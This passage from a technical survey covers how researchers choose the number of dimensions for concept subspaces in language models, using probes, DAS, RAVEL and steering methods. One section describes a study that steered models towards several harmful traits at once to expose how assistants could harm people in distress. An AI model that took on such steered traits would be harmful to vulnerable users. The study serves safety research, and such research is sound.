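For the seven values of k in the table, this takes 110 fits. The outer average estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of k, works on new data. The five outer folds may lead to different choices of k, and wide variation among them suggests that the data don't determine the rank. To get a single subspace, the researcher runs the inner loop once more on all the data.

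The correction is often small. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) predicts properties of nouns from word embeddings, and chooses the probe's penalty strength, rather than k, by the same held-out error that it reports. Choosing the penalty on inner folds instead moved the median errors by at most 0.01. Cho and colleagues compared nested with ordinary cross-validation and found differences of 0.005 in one model and 0.026 in another. Choosing k on the test set is therefore usually a much smaller mistake than finding the subspace on it.

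### Four ways to order the directions

A sweep needs an order in which to add directions. PCA orders them by variance and ignores the labels. A concept that accounts for little of the variance may appear only after hundreds of components, so its saturation rank can be large even if one well-chosen direction would be enough.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions along which the class averages are far apart compared with the spread within each class. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b, ordered by eigenvalue, where Σ_b is the covariance of the class averages and Σ_w is the average covariance within classes. K classes give at most K − 1 directions. When the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, Σ_w has no inverse, so the researcher has to stabilise it, for example by adding a small constant to its diagonal.

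Partial least squares (PLS) looks for directions along which the activations covary most with the label. Let X be the n × d matrix of centred activations and y the list of n centred labels. The steps are:

1. Compute w = Xᵀy and rescale it to length one.
2. Compute the scores t = Xw, one number per example.
3. Compute p = Xᵀt/(tᵀt), which measures how each coordinate of the activations moves with the scores, and subtract tpᵀ from X. This removes everything that a linear function of t can predict.
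4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on what remains of X until there are k sets of scores.
5. Train the probe on the k scores.

For a binary label, Xᵀy is a multiple of the difference in means, so the first PLS component is the difference in means. Later components adjust for noise that the first one shares with other directions. With several labels, y becomes a matrix Y, and w is the leading left singular vector of XᵀY.

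Reduced-rank regression first fits an ordinary linear regression that predicts a matrix of targets Y from the activations X, with coefficients B. It then applies PCA to the predictions XB and keeps the k leading directions V_k in target space. The corresponding directions in activation space are the columns of BV_k. Unlike PLS, this method does not favor directions along which the activations vary widely, because it selects directions only by their effect on the predictions. When the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, the first regression can fit the training data perfectly, so it needs a penalty on large coefficients. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* used such a penalty and found a much lower saturation rank with this method than with PCA.

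A small example shows how much the order matters. Suppose two equally common classes have averages that differ by 1 along the first coordinate and not at all along the second. Within each class, both coordinates follow a bell curve with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The best linear probe on the first k directions then has these accuracies:

| k | PCA | PLS | LDA or reduced-rank regression |
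|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 69% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | no second direction |

The second coordinate does not predict the class by itself, but it is correlated with the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first keeps the class difference at 1 and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. LDA finds this combination immediately, while PLS starts with the first coordinate alone and needs a second component to make the correction. The first principal component captures the noise shared by the two coordinates. The second principal component holds only 14% of the variance, but a probe using it alone would reach 76% accuracy.

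### A binary probe reads a single direction

A linear probe on k coordinates z = Uᵀh of an activation h computes a score a·z + b and predicts one of two classes from its sign. Since z = Uᵀh, the score equals (Ua)·h + b, where Ua is a single vector in the full activation space. The probe's decision therefore depends only on the activation's component along that vector, whether k is 1 or 1,000.

In the example above, PCA and PLS both reach their best accuracy at k = 2, but the resulting probe uses only the direction (1, −0.8), up to scale. Projecting the activations onto that direction alone would give the same accuracy. A binary concept therefore has a saturation rank of 1 for linear probes if the method can find the best direction directly. A higher rank means that the method needed several components to build that direction.

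A PLS curve that peaks at k = 3 thus shows that three components helped to estimate one direction from the available data. Using fewer leaves some noise uncorrected, while using more fits accidents of the training set and lowers held-out accuracy. The peak tends to move to higher k as the dataset grows, even though the network hasn't changed, because more labelled examples support more components. Cho and colleagues found peaks at 2 to 8 PLS components for answer correctness, and these are also counts of the components that helped to estimate one direction.

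A linear probe's decisions among K classes depend on the differences between its K weight vectors, and these differences span at most K − 1 dimensions. The probe therefore cannot provide evidence that a concept occupies more than K − 1 dimensions.

This limit applies to the probe, and the activations may contain more information about the concept. Researchers can look for this information with a nonlinear probe, which can detect differences in spread as well as in averages, or they can look outside the subspace. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, researchers deleted directions for a text's language and retrained the probes, which still had an accuracy of at least 0.9971.

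### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Naowarat and colleagues evaluate a subspace with four scores, each from training a linear probe. Retention is the accuracy of a probe for the concept inside the subspace, and leakage is the accuracy of a probe for it on what remains of the activations after deleting the subspace. The other two scores use a second concept that the subspace should not contain. Purity is the error rate of a probe for the second concept inside the subspace, so a high value is good. Interference is the error rate of a probe for the second concept on the remainder, so a high value means that deleting the subspace damaged information about that concept.

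A probe trained on an ideal subspace is as accurate as one trained on the whole activation (retention), while a probe trained on the activation with that subspace removed is only as accurate as always guessing the most common class (leakage). An ordinary sweep over the number of dimensions measures only retention.

For the text model BERT, the researchers used short biographies with labels for two genders and 28 professions. They found subspaces on the training set, trained the probes on the development set and scored them on the test set. A probe on the whole activation had an accuracy of 99.1% for gender and 74.7% for profession, compared with 53.5% and 30.0% for guessing. The subspaces from classifier weights and from the deletion method LEACE scored as follows, in per cent:

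| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, classifier weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Profession, classifier weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |

For gender, the two subspaces have identical retention, so a sweep would not distinguish them, although their leakage differs by 40 points. Both profession subspaces have slightly higher retention than the whole activation, which the researchers attribute to probes generalising better with fewer dimensions.

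A subspace's purity depends heavily on its number of dimensions. The gender subspace has a purity of 70.0%, so a probe inside it identifies profession 30% of the time, the same as always guessing the most common profession. But this subspace has only one dimension, which could hardly distinguish 28 professions. The LEACE subspace for profession has a purity of only 26.6%, so a probe inside it identifies gender 73% of the time. Some overlap is expected because some professions have far more men than women.

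Random subspaces gave a retention of 53.4% for profession, well above the 30.0% for guessing. In the speech model HuBERT, they gave 57.9% for 39 phones, compared with 87.8% for the whole activation and 7.8% for guessing. A network can spread information so widely that almost any few dozen directions carry much of it. A curve that rises with k is therefore informative only if it rises faster than the curve for random directions.

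### Widening a speaker subspace from 40 to 700 dimensions

Unlike gender and profession, speaker identity has an open-ended list of possible values. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a speaker subspace from five hours of speech by 40 people, using layer 11 of HuBERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They then trained the probes on 70% of the audio frames from each of 40 other speakers and tested them on the remaining 30%.

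A probe on the whole activation identified the speaker in 79.9% of frames. A 40-dimensional LEACE subspace retained only 48.9%, and its leakage was 54.4%. When the researchers instead estimated the subspace from the same 40 speakers they used for the probe, all four scores were close to ideal, and leakage fell to chance. Splitting the data only by recording, with the same speakers in every set, would have hidden the problem.

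They then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers and varied its dimension M. The second concept here is the phone, which a probe on the whole activation gets wrong in 12.2% of frames and guessing gets wrong in about 92%. The scores, in per cent, were:

| M | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
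| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

Retention and leakage both keep improving with more dimensions, while purity falls. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the saturation rank is 300 for retention and 500 for leakage. If purity matters most, 40 dimensions is the best of these options.

Purity falls partly because larger subspaces contain more phone information. With 40 speakers (M = 40), a probe's phone error was 89.0% on the LEACE subspace and 42.3% on a random subspace of the same size, so the LEACE subspace was far purer. But the probe could already identify the phone more than half the time from the random subspace, so any 700 of the 768 dimensions would contain most phone information. Scores for random subspaces at larger M would show how much of the later decline is specific to the speaker directions. Interference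 stays low up to 500 dimensions and rises sharply only when few dimensions remain outside the subspace.

### Fewer dimensions than classes

The saturation rank can be far below the number of classes when the list of classes is fixed. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, studied BERT and an older text model, ELMo. They trained a projection onto k dimensions together with a small neural network that predicts the label from the projection. They tried every k from 1 to 32, then doubled k repeatedly, and chose the smallest k whose held-out accuracy was within 0.05 of the best.

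One task had 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun", so the K − 1 bound was 44. Depending on the model and layer, 4 to 10 dimensions were enough. A second task had 45 labels for the grammatical relation between two words and needed only 3 to 6. Predicting which word another word depends on was harder and needed 11 to 21.

Even with these numbers, the class averages could span many more dimensions. A linear classifier needs only two dimensions to separate seven weekdays on a circle, or 45 points if noise is low enough. The neural network probe can also use curved boundaries. When Hernandez and Andreas replaced it with a linear classifier of the same rank, accuracy was generally a little lower, so they concluded that the subspaces encode some of the information nonlinearly.

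The chosen rank also depends on the tolerance. Errors on a rare tag barely lower plain accuracy, so a probe may ignore several rare tags and still score within 0.05 of the best. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies of the individual classes, would weight all tags equally and could lead to a higher rank.

### How labels and control tasks change the rank

The choice of labels affects the saturation rank even if the activations stay the same. Hernandez and Andreas replaced the 45 part-of-speech tags with smaller sets, for example by keeping only the verb tags and merging all others into a single tag. In layers where they found a smaller subspace for nouns or verbs within the part-of-speech subspace, it had roughly half the rank. In some BERT layers, they found no such subspace for nouns.

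Merging labels can also lower the maximum possible rank. The class averages for the ten values of a digit can span up to 9 dimensions, but only 1 if a researcher records just whether the digit is odd or even. But more labels do not always raise the rank. Shah and colleagues used 55 labels for kinds of harm, and their probes lay almost along one direction.

Kumar and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of a concept, centred the averages and applied SVD. They then chose the number of dimensions by parallel analysis, using 1,000 random shuffles of the labels instead of random datasets and the 99th percentile as the cutoff.

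In three language models, the median rank was 9, the mean was 18.3 and the maximum was 199. Concepts with more values could have higher ranks. The researchers excluded values with fewer than 30 correctly answered problems. For addition, this removed 58 to 78 of the 199 possible sums, depending on the model. The highest possible rank therefore depended on the amount of data as well as on the concept.

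They describe the test as showing whether the averages vary more than expected by chance, not as a measure of held-out accuracy. With thousands of examples, a direction can pass this test and still add almost nothing to a probe's accuracy. As a separate check, they applied LDA inside the subspace and used the one-standard-error rule with five-fold cross-validation, but the result did not change the subspace.

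Shuffling labels across examples destroys any relationship between inputs and labels, so held-out accuracy should stay at chance for every k. If it doesn't, information has leaked between the splits. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels by recognising the words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

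Hernandez and Andreas also applied their sweep to control tasks, which give words arbitrary labels. At layer 1 of BERT, the best accuracy was similar for real parts of speech (0.84) and the control (0.80), but the probe needed 5 dimensions for the real tags and 128 for the control. The real tags group words that the model already represents similarly, while predicting arbitrary labels requires almost all the information that distinguishes one word from another. Across all layers of both models, the part-of-speech control needed between 26 and 256 dimensions.

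Two results from these controls complicate the comparison. First, the control for predicting which word another depends on needed only 7 to 23 dimensions, about as many as the real task. Hernandez and Andreas suspect it was too easy because it has only three labels. Second, a fixed tolerance gives lower ranks when the best accuracy is low. For the control with 45 grammatical relations, the rank fell from 256 at layer 4 of BERT to 24 at layer 12, while the best accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.20. At layer 12, a probe needed an accuracy of only about 0.15 to count as close to the best, so the lower rank reflects poor performance rather than a more compact representation.

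The directions inside a trained probe also differ between real and control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applied SVD to the weights of a part-of-speech probe on a small language model, Pythia-410M, and kept the top k of its 15 directions, for k = 1, 4, 8 and 12. On a gradient-based measure of how strongly training acts on a subspace, the leading directions of the real probe scored higher than the later ones, while those of the control probe differed little. A smaller k generally raised the average score, though the score still changed at about the same time in training. Scores computed from a probe's leading directions are therefore comparable only at equal k.

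### Sweeping other scores

A sweep can use measures other than probe accuracy. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a subspace in which a language model represents the same reasoning similarly whether it is written as prose, code or mathematical notation. They wrote 324 short texts covering 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens. Each concept had three versions in each of six formats, including English, Chinese, Python and mathematical notation. They averaged the activations for each concept over all formats and versions, then applied PCA to the 18 averages.

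Their score compares the distances between texts with an ideal pattern, in which two texts are close if they share a concept and far apart otherwise. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. They increased k from 1 to 17, the most that 18 centred averages can span. At the best layer of each of three of their five models, the results were:

| k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
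|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.196 | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.310 | 0.317 | 0.323 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.364 | 0.366 | 0.371 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.265 | 0.330 | 0.354 | 0.366 | 0.368 | 0.374 |

Yuan and Su chose 10 dimensions, where the accuracy curve has flattened and the components hold 85% to 87% of the variance between concepts. Accuracy never falls as dimensions are added, so the peak is always at 17. For Llama, a tolerance of 0.05 gives k = 3 and a tolerance of 0.01 gives k = 8.

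The score flattens partly because its maximum is low. Only about 5% of all pairs of texts share a concept, and with so few, the rank correlation cannot exceed about 0.39, even if every pair that shares a concept is closer than every pair that doesn't. Llama's score at k = 10 is already 95% of that maximum, so adding dimensions can raise it only slightly. The sweep also seems to use the same texts to find the subspace and to score it, which tends to raise the score.

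In a separate test, Yuan and Su found a subspace from nine of the 18 concepts and scored the other nine. The scores were 0.28 for GPT-2 XL, 0.33 for Mistral and 0.31 for Llama, close to the original ones. But the maximum possible score rises to about 0.53 with nine concepts instead of 18, so the subspace separates new concepts noticeably less well than the ones it came from. The result is still evidence that the subspace captures something general, but it cannot show whether 10 is the right number of dimensions, because nine centred averages span at most 8.

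A matrix can also have many more independent directions than a task needs. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied the language model Llama-2-7b, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. They used its attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. Some heads copy a word's meaning and others copy its exact form. Each head reads and writes through a low-rank matrix. Adding the matrices of the 80 heads that most strongly copy meanings gives a "concept lens", and adding those of 80 heads that copy exact tokens gives a "token lens".

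The researchers multiplied activations by a lens and tested whether word arithmetic worked on the results, for example whether Athens − Greece + China was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. The concept lens raised accuracy from 47% with unmodified activations to 80%. Both lenses have full rank, meaning all their singular values are non-zero, so neither confines the activations to a smaller subspace. But accuracy stayed high when the researchers kept only the largest r singular values and set the rest to zero, for r as low as 256, one sixteenth of the full dimension.

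The 256 dimensions are for a lens that covers a whole set of tasks, including capital cities, family words and verb forms, so any single relation may occupy fewer. The test is also fairly easy, because the right word only has to be closer than the other words in the task. Distinguishing Beijing from a few dozen other capitals and countries takes less information than distinguishing it from every word the model knows, so a larger vocabulary could raise the rank at which accuracy starts to fall.

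## Change in behaviour as dimensions are swapped or steered

Probes can read a concept from dimensions that the network never uses, so researchers also count the dimensions that affect its behaviour. They choose a k-dimensional subspace and either swap the part of an activation inside it for the same part from another input, or steer by adding a vector from the subspace. They then measure how much the behaviour changes, and increase k until the effect stops growing.

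### Learning which directions to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a subspace to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) to test whether a network works like a given simple algorithm. Their smallest example is a network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1. The hypothesis is that the network stores p and q separately and then combines them.

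The network has two hidden units, whose values are the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. It outputs "true" if the two values sum to more than 1.8. Suppose the base input, whose output the researcher wants to change, is p = 0 and q = 1. Its hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94), which sum to 0.60, so the output is "false". The source input, which supplies the replacement values, is p = 1 and q = 1. Its hidden values are (0.60, 1.28), which sum to 1.88, so the output is "true".

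If the hypothesis is right, taking p from the source and q from the base should give "true". Swapping only the first hidden unit gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The swap fails because p lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), where the base has coordinate 0 and the source has coordinate 1. Swapping that coordinate gives (0.60, 1.28) and the answer "true", so one dimension is enough to carry p, although that dimension is not a single hidden unit.

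In a large network, nobody knows the direction in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. Label each pair with the output that the algorithm would give if the variable had its value from the source and everything else came from the base.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each activation by a rotation matrix R, which has d rows and d columns.
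4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with the label and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the error, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over many pairs.

The first k rows of R form Uᵀ, so the swapped activation is h_b + UUᵀ(h_s − h_b), where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the output after the swap matches the label. Even a useless subspace scores above zero, because in many pairs the swap should leave the answer unchanged.

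### Interchange accuracy against k

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS at three values of k on two tasks. In the first, small networks receive four objects and answer "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The hypothesis has two yes-or-no variables, one for each pair. In the second, the text model BERT decides whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. The hypothesis again has two yes-or-no variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". The scores were as follows, where k is the number of dimensions for each variable:

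| Network | Smallest k | Middle k | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs, 16 hidden units, layer 1 | 0.88 (k = 1) | 0.97 (k = 2) | 1.00 (k = 8) |
| Matching pairs, 32 hidden units, layer 1 | 0.93 (k = 2) | 0.97 (k = 4) | 0.99 (k = 16) |
| BERT, layer 7 | 0.65 (k = 64) | 0.65 (k = 128) | 0.67 (k = 256) |
| BERT, layer 9 | 0.96 (k = 64) | 0.99 (k = 128) | 1.00 (k = 256) |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.91 (k = 64) | 0.92 (k = 128) | 0.86 (k = 256) |

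With a tolerance of 0.05, the saturation rank is 2 for the network with 16 hidden units and 4 for the one with 32. For BERT at layer 9, the smallest k tested, 64, is already within the tolerance, so 64 dimensions are enough, but fewer might be too. Layer 7 would also get a saturation rank of 64, but its best score is only 0.67, so the two variables aren't there in a form that DAS can find.

A larger k doesn't always help, because the subspaces share a limited number of dimensions. At k = 256, the two variables take up 512 of BERT's 768 dimensions. In the matching networks, the largest k assigns every dimension of the layer to one variable or the other, leaving none for anything else.

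A larger k also gives the search more freedom to fit its training pairs. A k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has k(d − k) free parameters, which for BERT is 45,056 at k = 64 and 131,072 at k = 256. Each score in the table is the best of three runs with different random starting points, measured on the training pairs, so the curve could level off at a different k on new pairs.

### Why DAS needs a run for each k

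PCA orders its directions, so one computation gives the subspace for every k. In DAS, the researcher fixes k before training, and the k learned directions have no order, because rotating them within the subspace leaves it unchanged. Keeping 32 of the 64 directions from a finished run would therefore give an arbitrary half of the subspace. The best subspace for k = 32 also doesn't have to lie inside the best one for k = 64. Gradient descent cannot adjust k, because k is a whole number and the loss doesn't change smoothly with it.

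Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability at Scale* that testing every size in a layer with 1,024 dimensions would in principle take 1,024 runs. In practice, researchers try a few sizes and may miss the right one. They also have to repeat the sweep for each layer and token position.

Wu and colleagues' Boundless DAS replaces k, the fixed number of swapped dimensions, with an adjustable boundary b. For a single variable, and ignoring the lower boundary, rotated coordinate i gets a weight m = sigmoid((b − i)/β), which lies between 0 and 1. The new coordinate is (1 − m) times the base value plus m times the source value. The temperature β sets how gradual the boundary is. If b is 10 and β is 50, coordinate 8 has a weight of 0.51 and coordinate 40 a weight of 0.35, so both are partly swapped and gradient descent can move b. Training gradually lowers β. With b still at 10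 and β at 0.1, the weight is almost exactly 1 for coordinate 8 and almost exactly 0 for coordinate 40. For the final test, the method rounds every weight to 0 or 1, and the number of ones is the learned size.

Wu and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations, so R has 16.8 million entries. The model had to say whether a price lay between two bounds, and was right 85% of the time. Two hypotheses in which the model checks the price against the bounds separately reached an interchange accuracy of at least 0.85. Two others, in which it computes the midpoint of the range or treats the range as a single unit, peaked at about 0.72. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two hypotheses and 0.60 for the other two, so the gain over random was at least about 0.35 for the first two but only about 0.12 for the others.

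A learned boundary saves many runs, but it gives one size instead of a curve. The training objective in the paper rewards only correct outputs and has no penalty for size, so if extra dimensions do no harm, the learned size may not be the smallest that works. The researchers also forced all variables in a hypothesis to have the same size.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used Boundless DAS to study how language models choose pronouns. In a typical text, a technician is "they", a customer is "she", and the model must fill in the technician's next pronoun. It might retrieve the pronoun given for the technician (group binding), repeat the latest pronoun (recency), or use the pronoun it associates with the job (stereotype). The researchers trained a subspace for each mechanism in six models and tested it on a dataset designed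 to isolate that mechanism. Interchange accuracy was 0.70 to 0.89 for recency, 0.52 to 0.93 for group binding and 0.38 to 0.95 for stereotype. Guessing among three pronouns would give about 0.33.

The paper reports the layer and score of each subspace but not its final size, so we can't tell whether a stereotype takes more dimensions than recency does. The researchers concluded that the group binding and stereotype subspaces overlap, because their rotations often scored similarly when each was tested on all three datasets. Adding up the subspaces' sizes could therefore count any shared dimensions twice. Recency was more distinct. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, its rotation scored 0.99 on the recency dataset, compared with 0.26 for group binding and 0.14 for stereotype.

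### Changing one attribute without disturbing others

Interchange accuracy for a single variable doesn't penalise a swap for changing other things. When k = d, the swap replaces the whole activation, so the target attribute changes along with everything else about the input.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that measures both effects for cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. Suppose a researcher replaces the values in a "continent" subspace for Paris with those for Tokyo. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, so the model should now place Paris in Asia. The Iso score is the share of cases in which other attributes stay the same, so the model should still say that people in Paris speak French. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

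The researchers compared methods on Llama2-7B, using subspaces with about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. The Disentangle score can therefore rise and then fall with subspace size, k, so a researcher can choose the k where the score peaks without setting a tolerance.

A swap that did nothing would leave Iso close to 100% and Cause close to zero, for a Disentangle score of roughly 50%. Scores close to 50% are therefore poor. On entities that the methods hadn't seen in training, swapping the whole activation scored 40.5%, PCA 39.5%, a sparse autoencoder 48.6% and DAS 56.5%. A version of DAS that also trains on the Iso cases scored 60.1%.

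The best k depended on the method, even for the same attributes in the same model. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions and chose the size with the highest Disentangle score on separate development data. DAS did better on most attributes with larger sizes, such as 512 or 2,048. An adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. Its best size was usually 32 or 128 when a linear classifier could predict the attribute accurately. The version of DAS trained on both scores reached high Disentangle scores using 4% of the dimensions.

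Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with any method, including all five supervised ones. Changing a city's country also tended to change its language, and the same was true of latitude and longitude. A low Iso score can therefore mean that the model links two attributes, in which case a smaller k won't raise the score.

### Comparing steering vectors at equal length

Steering usually adds the same vector to the activations for every input, and the researcher chooses how long the vector is. This complicates comparisons between ranks, because adding directions usually makes the vector longer. Suppose a difference in means has components 3, 2, 1 and 1 along four perpendicular directions, and a researcher steers with its projection onto the first k of them. The projection has length 3 for k = 1, 3.6 for k = 2, 3.7 for k = 3 and 3.9 for k = 4. If steering works better at k = 4 than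 at k = 1, the reason might be that the vector is 29% longer.

Rescaling every vector to the same length removes this difference. Only 77% of the k = 4 vector's length then lies along the first direction, so the extra directions help only if they change behaviour more than the part of the first direction they replace. The best length can also differ with k, so the researcher should try several lengths at each k.

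The score must include the fluency of the text as well as the strength of the concept, because otherwise the longest vector tends to score highest. A long enough vector will make a model mention almost any concept, but often in broken or repetitive sentences.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) rescale each steering vector to length one, multiply it by a strength α and by the length of the current token's activation, and then add it to the activation. This makes α the size of the added vector relative to the activation, at every layer and in every model. They test α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On the AxBench benchmark, the score is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. For emotions and personality traits, the score is the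 strongest expression of the concept among settings where fluency and relevance both exceed 85 out of 100.

### Cross-validated ranks for different concepts

Contrastive covariance steering, the method in the same paper, uses examples of many concepts to filter one concept's steering vector. It works as follows:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average those averages to get a grand mean. The raw steering vector for the target concept is its average minus the grand mean.
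2. For each concept c, compute S_c, the average of (h − g)(h − g)ᵀ over its examples, where g is the grand mean. This matrix records how far the concept's activations lie from the grand mean in every direction.
3. Subtract r times the average matrix of the other concepts from the target's matrix, where r is a weight.
4. Take the k eigenvectors of the result with the largest eigenvalues. Along these directions, the target's activations lie far from the grand mean and those of other concepts don't.
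5. Project the raw vector onto these k directions and steer with the result.

The method projects a steering vector onto k directions and adds the result, so it adds only one vector whatever the value of k. If k equalled d, the dimension of the activation space, the projection would leave the vector unchanged. A chosen rank of 32 therefore doesn't mean that the model needs 32 separate steering vectors to express the concept.

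The filter matters when the examples share a side topic. When Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of a concept's examples from a single topic, the AxBench score for steering fell by 46% with the unfiltered vector and by 12% with the filtered one.

They chose k and r for each concept by three-fold cross-validation over the evaluation prompts, with a majority vote across the folds, and then chose the strength that scored highest. The strength wasn't cross-validated, so the reported scores are probably a little too high. For comparison, they also chose k with the same procedure for a steering method based on PCA of the target concept's activations. In the following table of ranks for seven emotions, the first number is for contrastive covariance and the second is for PCA:

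| Emotion | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 32 / 32 | 4 / 32 | 2 / 32 |
| Contempt | 32 / 32 | 4 / 16 | 16 / 32 |
| Disgust | 16 / 32 | 2 / 32 | 8 / 16 |
| Fear | 1 / 32 | 16 / 32 | 4 / 32 |
| Happiness | 4 / 16 | 16 / 16 | 4 / 16 |
| Sadness | 2 / 1 | 1 / 16 | 4 / 32 |
| Surprise | 2 / 32 | 16 / 32 | 16 / 16 |

PCA had the higher rank in 16 of the 21 cases. In 13 cases, its rank was 32, the largest the researchers chose for any concept, so a wider search might have found higher ranks. As in probe sweeps, PCA can need many components to include the directions that distinguish a concept.

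Contrastive covariance also chose very different ranks for the same emotion in different models, such as 1, 16 and 4 for fear. For the 50 concepts from AxBench, its median rank was 4 in Llama and Qwen and 2 in Gemma, but the ranks for individual concepts went from 1 to 32 in every model. In Llama, the two methods chose the same rank for only 11 of the 50 concepts.

These differences are weak evidence of how many dimensions the concepts have, because performance hardly depended on k, as Appapogu and colleagues also found for subspaces with an offset. When the researchers fixed k at 32 for every concept and tuned only r and the strength, the AxBench score fell from 0.78 to 0.75 in Llama and from 0.84 to 0.82 in Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 2. When performance varies this little with k, chance can determine which k is chosen, especially since AxBench has only 10 prompts per concept and each fold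 contains three or four.

The choice of fluency threshold can matter more than the choice of k. With a threshold of 85, contrastive covariance raised personality trait scores over unsteered models by 29% on average, compared with 24% for the best competing method, which moves activations towards the concept's distribution. With a threshold of 90 and new choices of k, r and strength, the gain was 17% for contrastive covariance and 25% for the competing method.

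### Searching ranks against coherence

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, steered models towards several harmful traits at once to study how assistants might harm people in distress. Adding several vectors at different layers can easily make the text incoherent. To limit this, they projected each vector onto the directions along which the model's activations normally vary, which they estimated by applying SVD to activations from 500 prompts, some about the traits and some general.

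They tried 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 of these directions, as well as the vectors without projection, and combined each option with several strengths, for 43 configurations including controls. Language models rated how strongly the text expressed the traits and how coherent it was. The researchers then looked for settings that no other setting beat on both counts. From these, they picked one that favoured coherence and one that favoured the traits:

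| Model | Favouring coherence | Favouring the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | rank 256, strength 1.0 | rank 128, strength 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | rank 32, strength 1.0 | rank 64, strength 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | rank 256, strength 1.0 | rank 128, strength 1.0 |

The chosen subspaces held more than about 60% of the variance of the activations. Their rank doesn't measure the size of any trait, because the directions describe the model's activations in general and all the traits share the same rank.

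The study also doesn't keep the steering vector's length equal when it compares ranks. Projecting a vector onto fewer directions can only shorten it, and the paper's formula multiplies the shortened vector by the strength without rescaling it. A lower rank therefore usually steers the model less strongly, as well as along fewer directions. Trying several strengths at each rank partly makes up for this, but comparing two ranks at the same strength still mixes the two effects. Even so, the chosen ranks follow no consistent pattern. The setting that favoured the traits had the higher rank in Qwen2.5-1.5B but the lower one in Qwen3-14B.

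### Subspaces that work through an inactive pathway

DAS looks for any subspace whose swap gives the right output, which may not be the subspace the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* For example, suppose a network turns an input x, which is either −1 or 1, into three hidden values (x, 0, x). It then ignores the first value and outputs twice the second plus the third. Since the second value is always 0, the output is x and comes entirely from the third value.

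When the base has x = 1 and the source has x = −1, swapping the coordinate along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1). The output becomes −2 + 1 = −1, the same as for the source. The swap works for every pair, so this direction has perfect interchange accuracy at k = 1. But the direction combines the first hidden value, which the next layer ignores, with the second, which never changes in normal use. The source's x is read from the first value, and the change in the second value changes the output.

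Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in the language model GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They tested for such directions by removing the part that has no effect on the next layer and repeating the swap. In the example, this leaves (0, 1, 0), where the base and the source both have the value 0, so the swap no longer does anything. The true direction, (0, 0, 1), has no such part, so the swap still works.

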